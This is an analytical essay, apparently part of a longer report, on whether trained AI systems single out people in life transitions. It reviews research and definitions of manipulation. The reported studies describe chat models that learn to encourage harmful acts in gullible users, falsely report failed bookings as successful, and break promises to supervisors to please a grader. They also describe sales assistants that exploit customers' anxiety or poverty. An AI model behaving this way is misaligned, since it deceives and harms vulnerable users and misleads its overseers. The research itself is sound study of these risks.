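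A system can follow a policy without having an intention. In the worked example, the policy could be a two-row table that recommends films if the user's routine is stable and clips if it is not. *Physics of RL* similarly distinguishes taking actions that earn a high reward from reasoning about the reward. It notes that, in the extreme case, a model could memorise a good action for every situation it met in training.

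Each claim needs different evidence. An investigator would establish an incentive by examining the reward, the horizon and how users respond, and a policy by comparing similar people in and out of transition. Outsiders could make that comparison without seeing the code. Evidence of an intention would have to come from the system's reasoning or internal workings, or from its behaviour in situations that training did not cover. For example, a two-row table that has learned to react to late-night scrolling and nappy orders will miss someone who has just emigrated, whereas a system looking for people in upheaval might recognise emigration as another opportunity.

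Evidence that training produces goals of this kind is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in a training run were more inclined to side with whatever they believed their grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the forum user vigji (2026) tried to reproduce this with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in many ways, so this does not refute the original result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always make a model more inclined to side with its grader.

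Whether the software had a goal makes little difference to a user whose feed fills with clips in the month after a funeral. It matters more to a regulator, because a rule requiring proof of intent would not cover a system that worked from a two-row table.

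## Evidence that AI systems single out susceptible people

The fifth premise of the argument is that training finds the strategy that earns the reward. The closest evidence for it is an experiment in which a chat model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in a few gullible users and to treat everyone else well. In other studies, researchers gave an assistant something to sell and recorded which customers it pressed hardest. Others examined real conversations and found that worrying ones were more common among vulnerable people. None of these studies tested whether a system influences people more strongly during a life transition, so each supports the premise only by analogy.

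### A model that learned whom to exploit

In 2024, Williams and colleagues took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose developers had already trained it to behave safely, and trained it further on the approval of simulated users. Another language model played the users. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The chat model replied to a batch of users with different backgrounds and problems.
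2. The simulator rated the conversations as those users would, and the researchers treated especially good ratings as a thumbs up and especially bad ones as a thumbs down.
3. Training made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely.
4. The updated model talked to new users, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising.

The model's replies varied at random, and when a reply that did slightly more to please the user earned a better rating, training made similar replies more common. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the training included no instruction to manipulate users. In a simulated booking service where the booking tool failed and users disliked hearing about the error, the model learned to say that the booking had gone through or to talk the user out of the trip.

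Williams and colleagues simulated therapy sessions in which users wanted to do something harmful, such as use drugs or steal, and varied how many of them would reward the model for encouraging it. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model encouraged those users and gave appropriate advice to the other 98%. It learned to do this without being told to treat the two groups differently.

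Suppose that one user in fifty is exploitable, as in the experiment, and that encouragement gains one point from an exploitable user and loses one point from anyone else. Encouraging everyone would change the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 points, while encouraging only the exploitable users would raise it by 0.02. The point values are invented, but targeting a rare group usually raises the average only slightly. The same is true of targeting people in transition, which is one reason to expect that training won't produce it. The experiment weakens that reason, because training produced a strategy that worked on only one user in fifty.

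The exploitable users' backgrounds made them seem gullible or overdependent, which gave the model strong hints about whom to target. Williams and colleagues report that the model still targeted these users when the text didn't describe them as gullible. Some other consistent difference between users was enough, just as a feed can identify new parents without a label for them.

The simulated users' traits were fixed, so the model could learn which users to target but not when a particular user would be easier to exploit. This limitation may matter less for single conversations, because a model that interacts with each user only once cannot distinguish a permanent trait from a temporary state. If people who mention a recent bereavement rewarded flattery more than others did, the same feedback loop could teach the model to flatter them.

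It is harder for a system to learn to hold back until a person reaches a transition, because the reward for waiting arrives in a later conversation. The therapy sessions consisted of a single reply. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and saw no clear increase in harmful behaviour compared with one or two, but training was unstable at those lengths, so this is weak evidence that longer horizons make no difference. Ten steps of conversation also take far less time than the ten weeks the video service in the worked example needed to profit from a push.

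The largest limitation is that the researchers decided how users would respond. A language model playing a gullible patient gives encouragement a thumbs up because its instructions imply that such a patient would. The experiment shows what training does if 2% of people behave that way, but not whether 2% of people actually do. Because the users were simulated, it also couldn't measure whether real people would follow the advice or change their preferences.

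The model was small even for 2024, although Williams and colleagues found the same kinds of harm in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. Its harmful behaviour was hard to notice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% exploitable users scored about the same as the original. When the researchers let it write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. The reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate or deceive users, supposedly for their own good, but rarely contained openly harmful motives.

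### Models that act on what their grader wants

Researchers have since asked whether training can teach a model something more general than a list of replies people like. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is the automated process that scores answers during training.

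Researchers made two copies of the same version of OpenAI's o3 and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other read the reverse. Both copies then did a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish the work.

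With a version from late in training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty. With an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

When a chat service is trained on ratings, the grader is either the user or a program that predicts what users will approve. A model that has learned to reason about what its grader will approve might not need thousands of rated conversations with new parents to learn what pleases them. It could infer that an exhausted parent would welcome reassurance and offer it, even if it was false. This would make the fifth premise easier to satisfy, since the model could find the strategy by reasoning as well as by trial and error.

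It is speculative to infer from this study that AI systems single out susceptible people. The models targeted an automated grader, if that counts as targeting, and no test compared susceptible users with others. The o3 versions studied had not gone through safety training, and OpenAI did not release them. Højmark and colleagues also warn that the tendency to reason about graders may depend on the setting. A model might follow rules of thumb about user satisfaction in ordinary chat and reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training. How much the tendency grew during training also varied between tests.

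### Assistants with something to sell

An airline customer asks a chat assistant whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and mentions being very short of money. The assistant recommends the refund in all 20 attempts. When the airline instructs it to promote the voucher, it recommends the voucher and gives the customer's lack of money as the reason.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested cases like this one. They wrote 540 everyday decisions in 12 areas, including health, housing, travel and insurance, each with two options. For each of 15 language models, they recorded which option the model recommended when it had no sales goal, and kept only the decisions on which it was consistent. They then made the other option the operator's goal. If the model switched its recommendation, the goal was the likely cause, because the model had consistently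 recommended the first option without it.

Each customer message came in two versions that differed by one sentence, in which the customer disclosed a vulnerability or, in the matched control, the opposite. Two other language models labelled each of the 619,600 replies. They counted a reply as exploitative if it used the customer's situation as a reason to take the promoted option, to decide at once or to stop asking other people.

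A control message can also draw an exploitative reply. An assistant might tell a calm customer that someone so clear-headed can safely decide today. To separate a general habit of using whatever the customer says from a tendency to use vulnerability, Jiang and colleagues calculated a difference-in-differences. Let V₁ and V₀ be the share of exploitative replies to vulnerable customers with and without the sales goal, and C₁ and C₀ the same shares for the controls. The targeting effect is

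τ = (V₁ − V₀) − (C₁ − C₀).

If the goal raised the share from 3% to 20% for anxious customers and from 3% to 13% for calm ones, τ would be 17 − 10 = 7 percentage points. The Peterborough experiment on house moves had the same structure, with movers in place of vulnerable customers and a home visit in place of the sales goal.

The table gives the effects for the nine open models together, when the operator stated the goal plainly.

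| The customer says they are | The matched control says they are | Targeting effect |
|---|---|---|
| too anxious to think clearly | calm and in no hurry | 6.7 points |
| very short of money | free of money worries | 10.4 points |
| unfamiliar with the subject | fairly knowledgeable | −3.4 points |
| without anyone to consult | able to ask family and friends | no clear effect |

Offering the assistant points for success, and telling it to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared, raised the effects to 11.6 points for anxiety and 15.8 for lack of money. When the operator told the assistant to hide its goal, the effect for anxiety disappeared in the open models, but the effect for lack of money hardly changed.

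The assistants also used different arguments for different people. With anxious customers, they mostly presented the promoted option as a relief. With customers short of money, they usually described its cost as a saving or an investment. With customers who had nobody to consult, they most often said the customer could rely on the assistant.

The operator's instructions in this experiment set the goal, but the plain version contained no instruction to use distress or poverty, and the models did so anyway. Jiang and colleagues did not train the models, so the results don't show where the tendency came from. It may have come from human sales writing, from earlier training on approval or from both. Either way, if a company then trained such a model on its sales, the training could strengthen a tendency the model already had.

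The newest models differed sharply. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol promoted the operator's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini promoted it in 31.3% of replies when the goal was plain, but its targeting effect for lack of money was −6.7 points, meaning it used money as an argument less often with customers who had little. It advised one of them not to buy the seat selection that the airline wanted it to sell. The newest Gemini model in the study had targeting effects of 19.4 points for anxiety and 21.6 for lack of money. More capable models therefore don't necessarily exploit vulnerability, and something in how developers train them evidently makes a large difference.

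None of the four disclosures describes a life transition, though a transition can cause any of the circumstances they describe. Someone who has lost a job may be both anxious and short of money. Someone who has just moved to a new town is more like the customer who doesn't know the subject, and the models used that disclosure less often than the control. A widow may have nobody to consult, but that disclosure had no clear effect. The results therefore do not imply that assistants would exploit every transition. A direct test would need a new pair of sentences, such as one saying that the customer moved house two weeks ago and one saying they have lived there for ten years.

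The experiment used invented customers, single replies and choices between two options. It measured what the assistants wrote, not how people responded. Jiang and colleagues cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that did measure people's choices. Advisers based on GPT-4o with a hidden objective raised people's odds of choosing the worse option five- to eightfold, and people still rated them as helpful. Jiang and colleagues' summary of that experiment does not compare vulnerable people with others.

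Jiang and colleagues also tested whether software could recognise exploitation from the conversation alone. Trained detectors distinguished exploitative sales pushes from other sales pushes with about 79% accuracy using only the reply, and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. General-purpose language models used as judges averaged at most 62%. The trained detectors worked nearly as well on models that were not in their training data, but less well on unfamiliar vulnerabilities. When the researchers left one of the four disclosures out of training, the chance that a detector ranked an exploitative reply above another push fell to 73%, against 84% for a comparable detector trained on all four. A detector trained on anxiety and poverty might therefore miss a reply that exploits a bereavement.

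### Vulnerable users of Claude

Real conversations can show whether vulnerable people have different exchanges with an assistant, but not why. Sharma and colleagues rated 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for whether they could lead users to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgments that were not their own, or act against their values. They called this disempowerment potential because a single transcript rarely shows whether the harm took place.

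The researchers also rated how vulnerable each user seemed. According to Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 40 showed mild vulnerability, one in 55 moderate and one in 330 severe. Together, these make up about one in 22 conversations. The share involving a life transition is unknown because the study counted transitions together with other sources of vulnerability.

The more vulnerable the user seemed, the more often the conversation had moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Signs that the user had acted on the conversation, or had come to believe something false, also became more common. We would expect this pattern if Claude had learned to exploit vulnerable people, but several ordinary causes would produce it too.

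People in a crisis may ask for different things. Sharma and colleagues found that users usually sought these outputs, by asking for a verdict on a partner or a message they could send unchanged. Claude might have given the same answer to anyone who asked. People in a crisis also probably talk more about relationships than about code, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had disempowerment potential, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

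The rating method may inflate the association. The same model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated both the user's vulnerability and the assistant's behaviour in each conversation, so a dramatic transcript could raise both ratings. More than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels. The study is therefore evidence of a correlation between vulnerability and worrying conversations, but it does not show that Claude singled anyone out.

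It also found that, in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a thumbs up more often than average. Training a model directly on these ratings would make such conversations more common. If vulnerable users have more of these conversations, the training might also teach the model to behave differently with those users, as in the simulated therapy sessions.

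Approval fell below average when users seemed to have acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, often because they regretted doing so. It stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief, perhaps because they had not noticed. A longer horizon rewarded the video service for pushing people, but here it could protect them, because a reward that included regret a week later would favour different advice from one based only on an immediate thumbs up.

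Instead of training on raw ratings, developers often train a preference model to score answers and use its scores as the reward. Sharma and colleagues tested this alternative by writing 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, drawing 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and letting a preference model pick the best. The share of disempowering picks changed little when the preference model had more answers to choose from, so this particular reward would have taught the model neither to disempower people nor to stop doing so.

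It is easier to test whether a model changes its answer because someone has mentioned a life event. *DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models questions whose answers should not depend on who is asking. The researchers put a short text before each question, as an assistant that remembers the user might. Some texts disclosed a major event, such as a bereavement, a serious illness or the loss of a job, and others were meaningless filler. The researchers classified each step of the model's stated reasoning by the value it appealed to, such as preventing harm or respecting feelings, and measured how much the sequence of values changed.

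Filler changed the reasoning no more than repeating the same question did, within the margin of error. A life event raised one measure of change 78% above that ordinary variation in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 23% above it in Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model. These models evidently respond to the kinds of events that people in transition tell chatbots about.

A changed line of reasoning can be kinder or more manipulative, and Fang and colleagues did not measure whether it steered the user. They included life events mainly to check that their method could detect a large change. But their design avoids the main problem in the Claude data, because they kept the question the same and changed only the event.

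### How much personal information adds

The evidence is mixed on whether AI assistants influence people more when they have personal details about them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind researchers had 992 people talk to a chat model about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. One group's model was given no background information about them, another's had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third's had a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, which covered life events as well as personality and hobbies.

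With each session, people felt closer to the model and found it more competent and useful. This happened at about the same rate in all three groups, so repeated contact mattered more than personal information. In a test at the end of the study, participants also didn't accept impossible suggestions more often when the model had personal information about them.

The exceptions were exploratory results, and some could be due to chance. Among people whose model remembered earlier conversations, the rate of disclosing personal details grew faster, and they may have been more willing to accept the model's plausible suggestions. After the first session, both groups with personalised models were less willing to follow advice than the group without one. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a model may put people off if it seems to know them too soon.

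Studies also disagree about whether personalising a message makes it more persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes experiments in which personalisation made messages about three percentage points more persuasive, and others in which the effect was small or absent. It also reports that training a model on whether people were convinced makes it more persuasive. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews one large study in which the number of facts in a model's messages mattered more than personalisation, and another in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

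A seller who could gain only three points from a detailed profile would have less reason to collect one. These results also make the fifteenfold rise in susceptibility assumed in the worked example look less likely. However, the experiments mostly tailored messages to stable characteristics, such as age, politics or personality, and did not vary when the message arrived. A person might be no easier to persuade than average over a year but much easier in the six weeks after a divorce, and a study that measured them once would probably miss the difference.

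The finding about repeated contact suggests another way transitions could matter. Parents who are awake at night, or people who have moved away from their friends, may talk to an assistant more often. If closeness grows with every session, they could become more open to its influence even if it treats them the same as everyone else. Comparing the assistant's replies to different users would not reveal this, because the difference would be in how much they used it.

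### Apps that learn when to suggest a walk

Health researchers have built systems designed to learn when to intervene. HeartSteps is a phone app that suggests short walks to people who are not very active. In its first trial, 37 adults used it for 42 days. According to *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization*, the app randomized whether to send a suggestion up to five times a day, at times participants had chosen, and sent nothing if its sensors showed they were already walking.

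Sending suggestions at random produces the data that a system needs to learn, though it is not itself learning. Each person went through at least 210 decision points, and the researchers counted the person's steps in the 30 minutes after each one. They compared the half hours with and without a suggestion to measure its effect. *Practical Considerations for Data Collection and Management in Mobile Health Micro-randomized Trials* (2018) reports that the effect had become undetectable by day 29, apparently because people got used to the suggestions.

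The second version used those results as a starting point for an algorithm that decided when to send suggestions. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) describes a 90-day trial of this version among people with mildly raised blood pressure. The algorithm is a contextual bandit, a simple form of reinforcement learning that chooses an action based on the current situation and learns from the immediate result. It uses Thompson sampling, which selects each action with a probability equal to its estimated chance of being the best.

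For example, the algorithm might estimate an 80% chance that sending a certain person a suggestion at lunchtime on a dry day is better than sending nothing. It would then send one on about four in five such days. If the person ignored these suggestions, the estimate would fall and the algorithm would send fewer, but if they responded well on weekday evenings, it would send more at those times. *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026) describes the algorithm as having an "evolving belief" about when a participant is most receptive.

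Because such an algorithm acts partly at random, it is hard to tell whether it has learned a person's pattern. It may seem to favour someone's evenings because of a run of chance results. *Did we personalize?* (2023) uses resampling to check whether apparent personalisation in a later HeartSteps trial with 91 users could have arisen by chance. Researchers who suspected a shopping feed of singling out people in transition would need a similar check.

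The early loss of effect is another reason to design the algorithm to be selective. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), which discusses four HeartSteps deployments, warns that prompting people too often burdens them, makes them stop noticing the prompts and can lead them to give up the app. If only a limited number of suggestions will work, it is better to save them for moments when people are receptive. The video service that could push each user only once had the same reason to wait for a transition, though its purpose was very different.

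Larger health programmes show that prompts can work for many people, but provide less evidence about timing. In *NudgeRank* (2024), 84,764 users of a health app received personalised messages every day for 12 weeks and took 6.17% more steps than 84,903 similar users who received none. Because the study compared messages with no messages, it cannot show how much of the gain, if any, came from their timing.

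HeartSteps is therefore the clearest case of a deployed system designed to learn when each person is receptive. The contexts it uses, such as the weather, the time and recent physical activity, change within hours or days. A life transition lasts for months and happens rarely, so one person's data would contain few examples to learn from. The 2026 digital twin addresses a milder form of this shortage by training first on data from about 1,500 people in another study, more than ten times as many as in any single HeartSteps deployment. A company with millions of users could likewise pool their data to learn about transitions, and could add the number of weeks since a house move as a context.

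### The same person in and out of transition

None of these studies compared how a system treats or affects the same person during a life transition and outside one. Comparing a new parent with someone who has no children mixes the effect of the birth with every other difference between them. Comparing the parent with herself a year earlier would remove the differences that stay constant.

One half of the test concerns the person. *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* sets out a HeartSteps trial that lasts a year and randomises its walking suggestions throughout. Over a year, some participants will probably move house, change jobs or lose a relative. Let T₁ and T₀ be a person's average steps with and without a suggestion in the three months after such an event, and S₁ and S₀ the same averages in settled months. The transition has made the person more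 responsive if

(T₁ − T₀) − (S₁ − S₀)

is positive. Because suggestions lose their effect over time, someone who moved house in the tenth month might seem less responsive only because the app was no longer new. The researchers would have to compare them with participants at the same stage who had not moved. They would also need many more people than HeartSteps has usually had, since few participants would be bereaved in any one year.

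A simulation like that of Williams and colleagues could test whether a model learns when to target people as well as whom. Each user would appear twice with the same character, once in settled life and once just after a move, and would reward flattery only after the move. If the trained model flattered users only then, it would have learned timing. To test whether it would also learn to wait for the move, the researchers would have to link each user's conversations and reward the model for the whole series. That requires more stable training over long horizons than they had in 2024.

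Simulated users would still respond only as their designers expected. Seeing what deployed systems do would require following real people through a transition and recording what the software showed or told them before and after. Sharma and colleagues could not do this because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. Such a study would need volunteers willing to share their feeds and chats for a year or more, and most would have to join before they knew their lives were about to change.

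## When well-timed influence is manipulation

A midwife visits in the first days after a birth because that is when the parents have the most questions. A stop-smoking clinic might phone a patient in the week after a heart diagnosis, hoping that the news will make quitting easier. Both choose the moment partly for its effect, and few people would call either manipulative. If some well-timed influence is manipulation, it must be because of something besides the timing.

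The timing of a message can be wrong even though every message has to arrive at some moment. Defenders of nudges, which are small changes to how people encounter a choice, argue that some influence is unavoidable, since a surgeon has to mention either the survival rate or the death rate first. The philosopher Robert Noggle answers this argument in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), his survey of the debate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Passengers on a crowded underground train cannot help bumping into each other, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out through the closing doors. Similarly, an advertiser has to reach a parent at some hour, but may still be at fault for choosing the hour when she is least able to refuse.

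### Four cases

Definitions of manipulation are easiest to compare on the same examples. The four used here are invented.

- A city council writes to everyone who moved house in the past month and offers a free one-month bus pass. The letter includes a route map and explains that the council wants fewer cars on the road.
- At 3 a.m., a shopping feed shows an expensive cot to an anxious parent. Training on sales has led the feed to show such products at that hour to people who behave as she does, and she does not know this.
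- A widower talks every evening to a companion app, a chat program that plays the part of a friend. When he mentions that old colleagues have invited him to dinner, the app replies that they never really understood him and that it will miss him. The company trains the app to make conversations longer.
- Three weeks after a birth, a parent sees an advertisement for life insurance. It has a clear label and a line explaining that she is seeing it because she recently had a child.

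*Socio Digital Vulnerability* (2023) describes a hypothetical man who resembles the widower. He has no disability, but he starts drinking after a trauma and may become attached to a chatbot. Such a man is often easy to exploit, but he isn't in any of the groups the law usually treats as vulnerable.

### Hidden influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulating people as intentionally and covertly influencing their decisions "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their decision. The vulnerabilities include biases that almost everyone has and an individual's particular fears or debts.

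Susser and colleagues give an example that depends on timing. A doctor who advertises contact details on a health website is probably not manipulating anyone. But they would call it manipulative if a psychiatrist's advertisements reached only people who seemed to be depressed, and only at the hours when those people were likely to feel worst.

The cot closely matches manipulation if someone intended the influence. The bus pass does not, because the letter is open about its purpose and the map corrects a newcomer's ignorance instead of exploiting it. Susser and colleagues similarly distinguish nutrition labels, which help people think, from placing healthy food at eye level, which relies on their not thinking. The companion app is harder to classify. The widower can see that the reply discourages him from going out, but he cannot see that training rewarded replies that kept people talking,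 so he may mistake the reply for a friend's concern.

The main objection is that some manipulation is not hidden. A teenager who nags for a new phone makes the aim clear, and people being guilt-tripped usually know what the other person wants. Susser and colleagues suspect that most such cases are attempts at covert influence that failed to stay hidden. That reply doesn't work well for advertising. If the insurance advertisement added that good parents have already signed up, a mother could recognise the appeal to guilt and still buy the policy because of it.

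*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested how much influence remains once people can see it. The researchers had 488 people ask a chat model for advice. They had told the model to covertly steer each person towards a harmful belief, for example by pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For about half of the participants, a notice appeared after the third reply. From then on, they could see which replies used a manipulative tactic, how it might be affecting them and what hidden aim it might serve. On a 0 to 100 scale, participants moved 15.3 points towards the harmful belief without these disclosures and 3.3 points with them.

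Much of the influence's power in that setting evidently came from being hidden. But the disclosures lowered people's intention to act on the advice by only about 0.5 standard deviations, while their rating of how ethical the model was fell by 0.85, so people could think much less of the adviser and still plan to follow some of the advice. The notices were also far more informative than the word "advertisement", and they were accurate only because the model planned its tactics openly before each reply. When the researchers asked another model to identify the tactics from the conversation alone, it hardly agreed with human judges. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary label would protect a frightened parent. Susser and colleagues also think a bare notice is not enough, because people need to understand who is manipulating them and how.

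Klenk (2023) also raises a moral objection in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*. If an influence stops being manipulation once the victim notices it, the obvious remedy is to teach victims to be more alert, which puts the burden on the exhausted parent rather than the company.

### Reason, trickery and pressure

Many philosophers define manipulation by what it does to a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry shows how hard this is to state exactly. If manipulation has to bypass deliberation altogether, as people imagine subliminal messages do, none of the four cases qualifies. Even at 3 a.m., the parent reads the price and thinks about it. If manipulation includes any influence other than giving reasons, then graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview also count.

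Massimo Renzo's definition falls between these. He says manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The widower has good reasons to see his friends, and the app makes it harder for him to give those reasons their proper weight. The case of the cot is less clear, because wanting a quiet night is also a good reason. Whether the parent has responded badly to her reasons depends on whether we judge by what matters to her at 3 a.m. or at noon.

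On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone into a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an emotion that does not suit the situation or too much attention to something unimportant. An advertisement implying that an expensive cot will stop a baby crying would be trickery if it does not. But the advertisement would be trickery at any time of day, and showing it at night would only make it more likely to succeed. Michael Cholbi's extension of the account comes closer to explaining what is wrong with the timing itself. He suggests that manipulators can also exploit worn-down resistance to temptation, so that people form intentions that conflict with their considered values. For example, a parent who had decided the cot was too expensive might buy it on the fourth night of poor sleep.

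The pressure account starts from influence that penalizes refusal without removing the choice. In one standard example, a patient who doubts that a drug is the best option takes it because the doctor would otherwise be upset. The companion app's message that it will miss the widower applies similar pressure, as would an insurance advertisement that made parents feel guilty. Neither has to involve a falsehood. The account explains nagging and guilt trips well, but not deception, which can work on people who feel no pressure.

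In 1978, Joel Rudinow defined manipulation as influence through deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. This definition covers all the obvious examples but doesn't explain what they have in common. Noggle proposed in 2025 that manipulation induces a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or a choice against one's own better judgement. By that standard, a feed manipulates a parent if it leads her to buy a cot she believes she shouldn't buy, but not if she chose the cot weeks ago and only finds time to order it at night.

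### When nobody intends it

Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with intentions. The council and the insurer have staff with intentions, but nobody may have intended the feed to wait until 3 a.m. For AI systems, Carroll and colleagues describe four properties a definition could use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Training on sales gives the feed an incentive, and the parent's ignorance makes its influence covert. Intent and harm are harder to establish.

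Carroll and colleagues say that a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also cite a more detailed definition by Ashton, under which a system intends a result if four conditions hold:

1. It could have acted differently.
2. It can observe whether the result occurs.
3. It foresees that its action will cause the result.
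4. The result benefits it.

The feed could have shown the cot at noon, it records sales, and training rewards it for making them. If predicting a purchase rate counts as foresight, the feed intends the sale. It is much less clear that the feed intends to exploit exhaustion, because it may represent only hours and clicks. Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation seems to require the intention to exploit as well.

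If a definition of manipulation leaves out intent, it can include accidents. A feed that tries products at random will sometimes show a cot to an exhausted parent, and Carroll and colleagues consider a definition that counts this as manipulation too lax. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses intent to separate such accidents from a systematic pattern that brings about an outcome. For a trained system, a definition may need to require only a consistent pattern.

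In ordinary usage, manipulation does not always require a conscious plan. In an example by Kate Manne, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, which makes them feel guilty. She seems to be manipulating them, though she does not consciously intend to. Marcia Baron argues that a manipulator need only want someone to do something and be reckless about how to bring it about. A company that trains a companion app to lengthen conversations, and never checks what it says to bereaved people, could meet that description.

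Klenk goes further and makes indifference the defining feature. On his view, an influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and the influencer did not choose it in order to reveal reasons to the person. This definition requires no wish to harm or deceive, so it fits trained systems well. It also covers cases where someone gives good reasons only for their effect. The insurance advertisement might truthfully tell a mother that a child now depends on her income. If the insurer chose that sentence only because it sold the most policies, it is manipulation on Klenk's view, even though the sentence reveals a reason.

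A drawback of this view is that it counts a great deal of influence as manipulation. If the council tested ten letters and sent the one with the highest take-up, without caring whether it informed anyone, its bus pass letter would be manipulation too. So would almost everything shown by a recommender that learns only from clicks. The view may be right about all of these cases, but it gives no way to distinguish showing someone a cot at 3 a.m. from showing them the same cot at noon.

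### Harm, and the use of a weakness

Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms someone if she would have been better off on balance without it. Suppose a feed shows a parent a cot at 3 a.m. because she is too tired to compare prices, and she buys it. If the cot is well made, the baby sleeps and she never regrets the price, then by this definition the feed did not harm her.

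Few philosophers consider such a sale innocent. Susser and colleagues argue that manipulation always harms the way a person decides, even when it leads to something the person wanted, although a large enough benefit can outweigh this harm. Renzo describes the manipulator as using a person's own ability to reason as a tool for someone else's ends. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, disagrees in part, arguing that a person can be manipulated and remain fully autonomous, so researchers have to show by experiment that a technology reduces autonomy. Even if that is right, one can object more narrowly that the sale depended on her being too tired to judge the offer.

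In *Against Algorithmic Exploitation of Human Vulnerabilities*, Strümke, Slavkovik and Stachl (2023) focus on this use of a weakness. They call people vulnerable if a "permanent or momentary" psychological characteristic makes it particularly hard for them to choose autonomously and consider the consequences. "Momentary" extends the definition to an exhausted parent or a grieving man. They worry that models will infer and exploit such states unintentionally. For example, a feed trained on engagement does no harm by showing more taco recipes to someone who likes them, but depressed people may engage more with hopeless posts, so the feed shows them more and may make the depression worse.

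They argue that decisions based on such inferences could count as manipulation. This avoids the problem of intent, because the fault lies in the information the model uses. But using an inferred weakness cannot be wrong in itself, because software that keeps advertisements away from grieving people relies on the same kind of inference, as do the suicide-prevention tools that Strümke and colleagues mention.

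A difference in treatment may also have an innocent cause. Strümke and colleagues propose giving a model data on people with low impulse control and on a comparison group. If the model picks out significantly more of the first group as likely buyers, they conclude that it probably exploits the weakness. A model that sells nappies would fail a similar test for exhaustion, because parents of babies are more likely to be exhausted.

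### Where the definitions disagree

The table shows how each definition classifies the four cases.

| Manipulation is | Bus pass | Cot at 3 a.m. | Companion app | Labelled insurance advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hidden influence that exploits a weakness | No | Yes, if someone intended it | Probably, since its aim is hidden | No |
| interference with a person's response to reasons | No | Unclear | Yes, if intended | Only if it distorts the risk |
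| trickery | No | Only if it misleads her or wears her down | Yes, if what it says about his friends is false | Only if it misleads her |
| pressure | No | Probably not | Yes | Only if it works through guilt |
| covert, harmful influence that the system has an incentive and intent to exert | No | Intent and harm unclear | Intent unclear | No, since it is open |
| use of an inferred vulnerability | No | Yes | Yes, if it responds to his grief | Only if it selects anxious parents |
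| influence chosen without regard to revealing reasons | Only if chosen purely for take-up | Yes | Yes | Only if chosen purely for sales |

The companion app comes out worst on almost every definition, and the bus pass comes out best. The definitions differ most on the cot advertisement. Timing also matters most there, because the same advertisement would be unremarkable at noon.

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will settle such cases. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions, only features that make an influence more or less like the clearest examples. Anne Barnhill recommends that, for many practical purposes, we identify the feature that prompts the accusation of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is objectionable. Here the feature is timing, so the question is whether timing an influence to a life transition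 makes it objectionable.

### A need or a lowered guard

To test whether a suggestion's timing is manipulative, we can first ask whether the system would make the same suggestion, in the same way, to the same person once their life had settled. If it would, any fault lies in something other than the timing, such as a false claim. If it would not, we can then ask whether the system is responding to a new need or to the person's weakened ability to judge an offer by their own standards, which can result from exhaustion, panic or loneliness.

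Let A(n, g) be the probability that someone accepts an offer. The first number, n, is 1 if the transition has given them a need for it and 0 if not. The second, g, is 1 if their guard is down and 0 if it is up. The total effect of the transition is then

A(1, 1) − A(0, 0) = [A(1, 0) − A(0, 0)] + [A(1, 1) − A(1, 0)].

The first bracket is the effect of need, and the second is the effect of the lowered guard. Suppose 0.1% of people without a baby, 2% of rested new parents and 5% of exhausted new parents would buy the cot. Need then adds 1.9 percentage points and the lowered guard adds 3. About three of every five cots the feed sells to exhausted parents go to people who would have refused after a good night's sleep.

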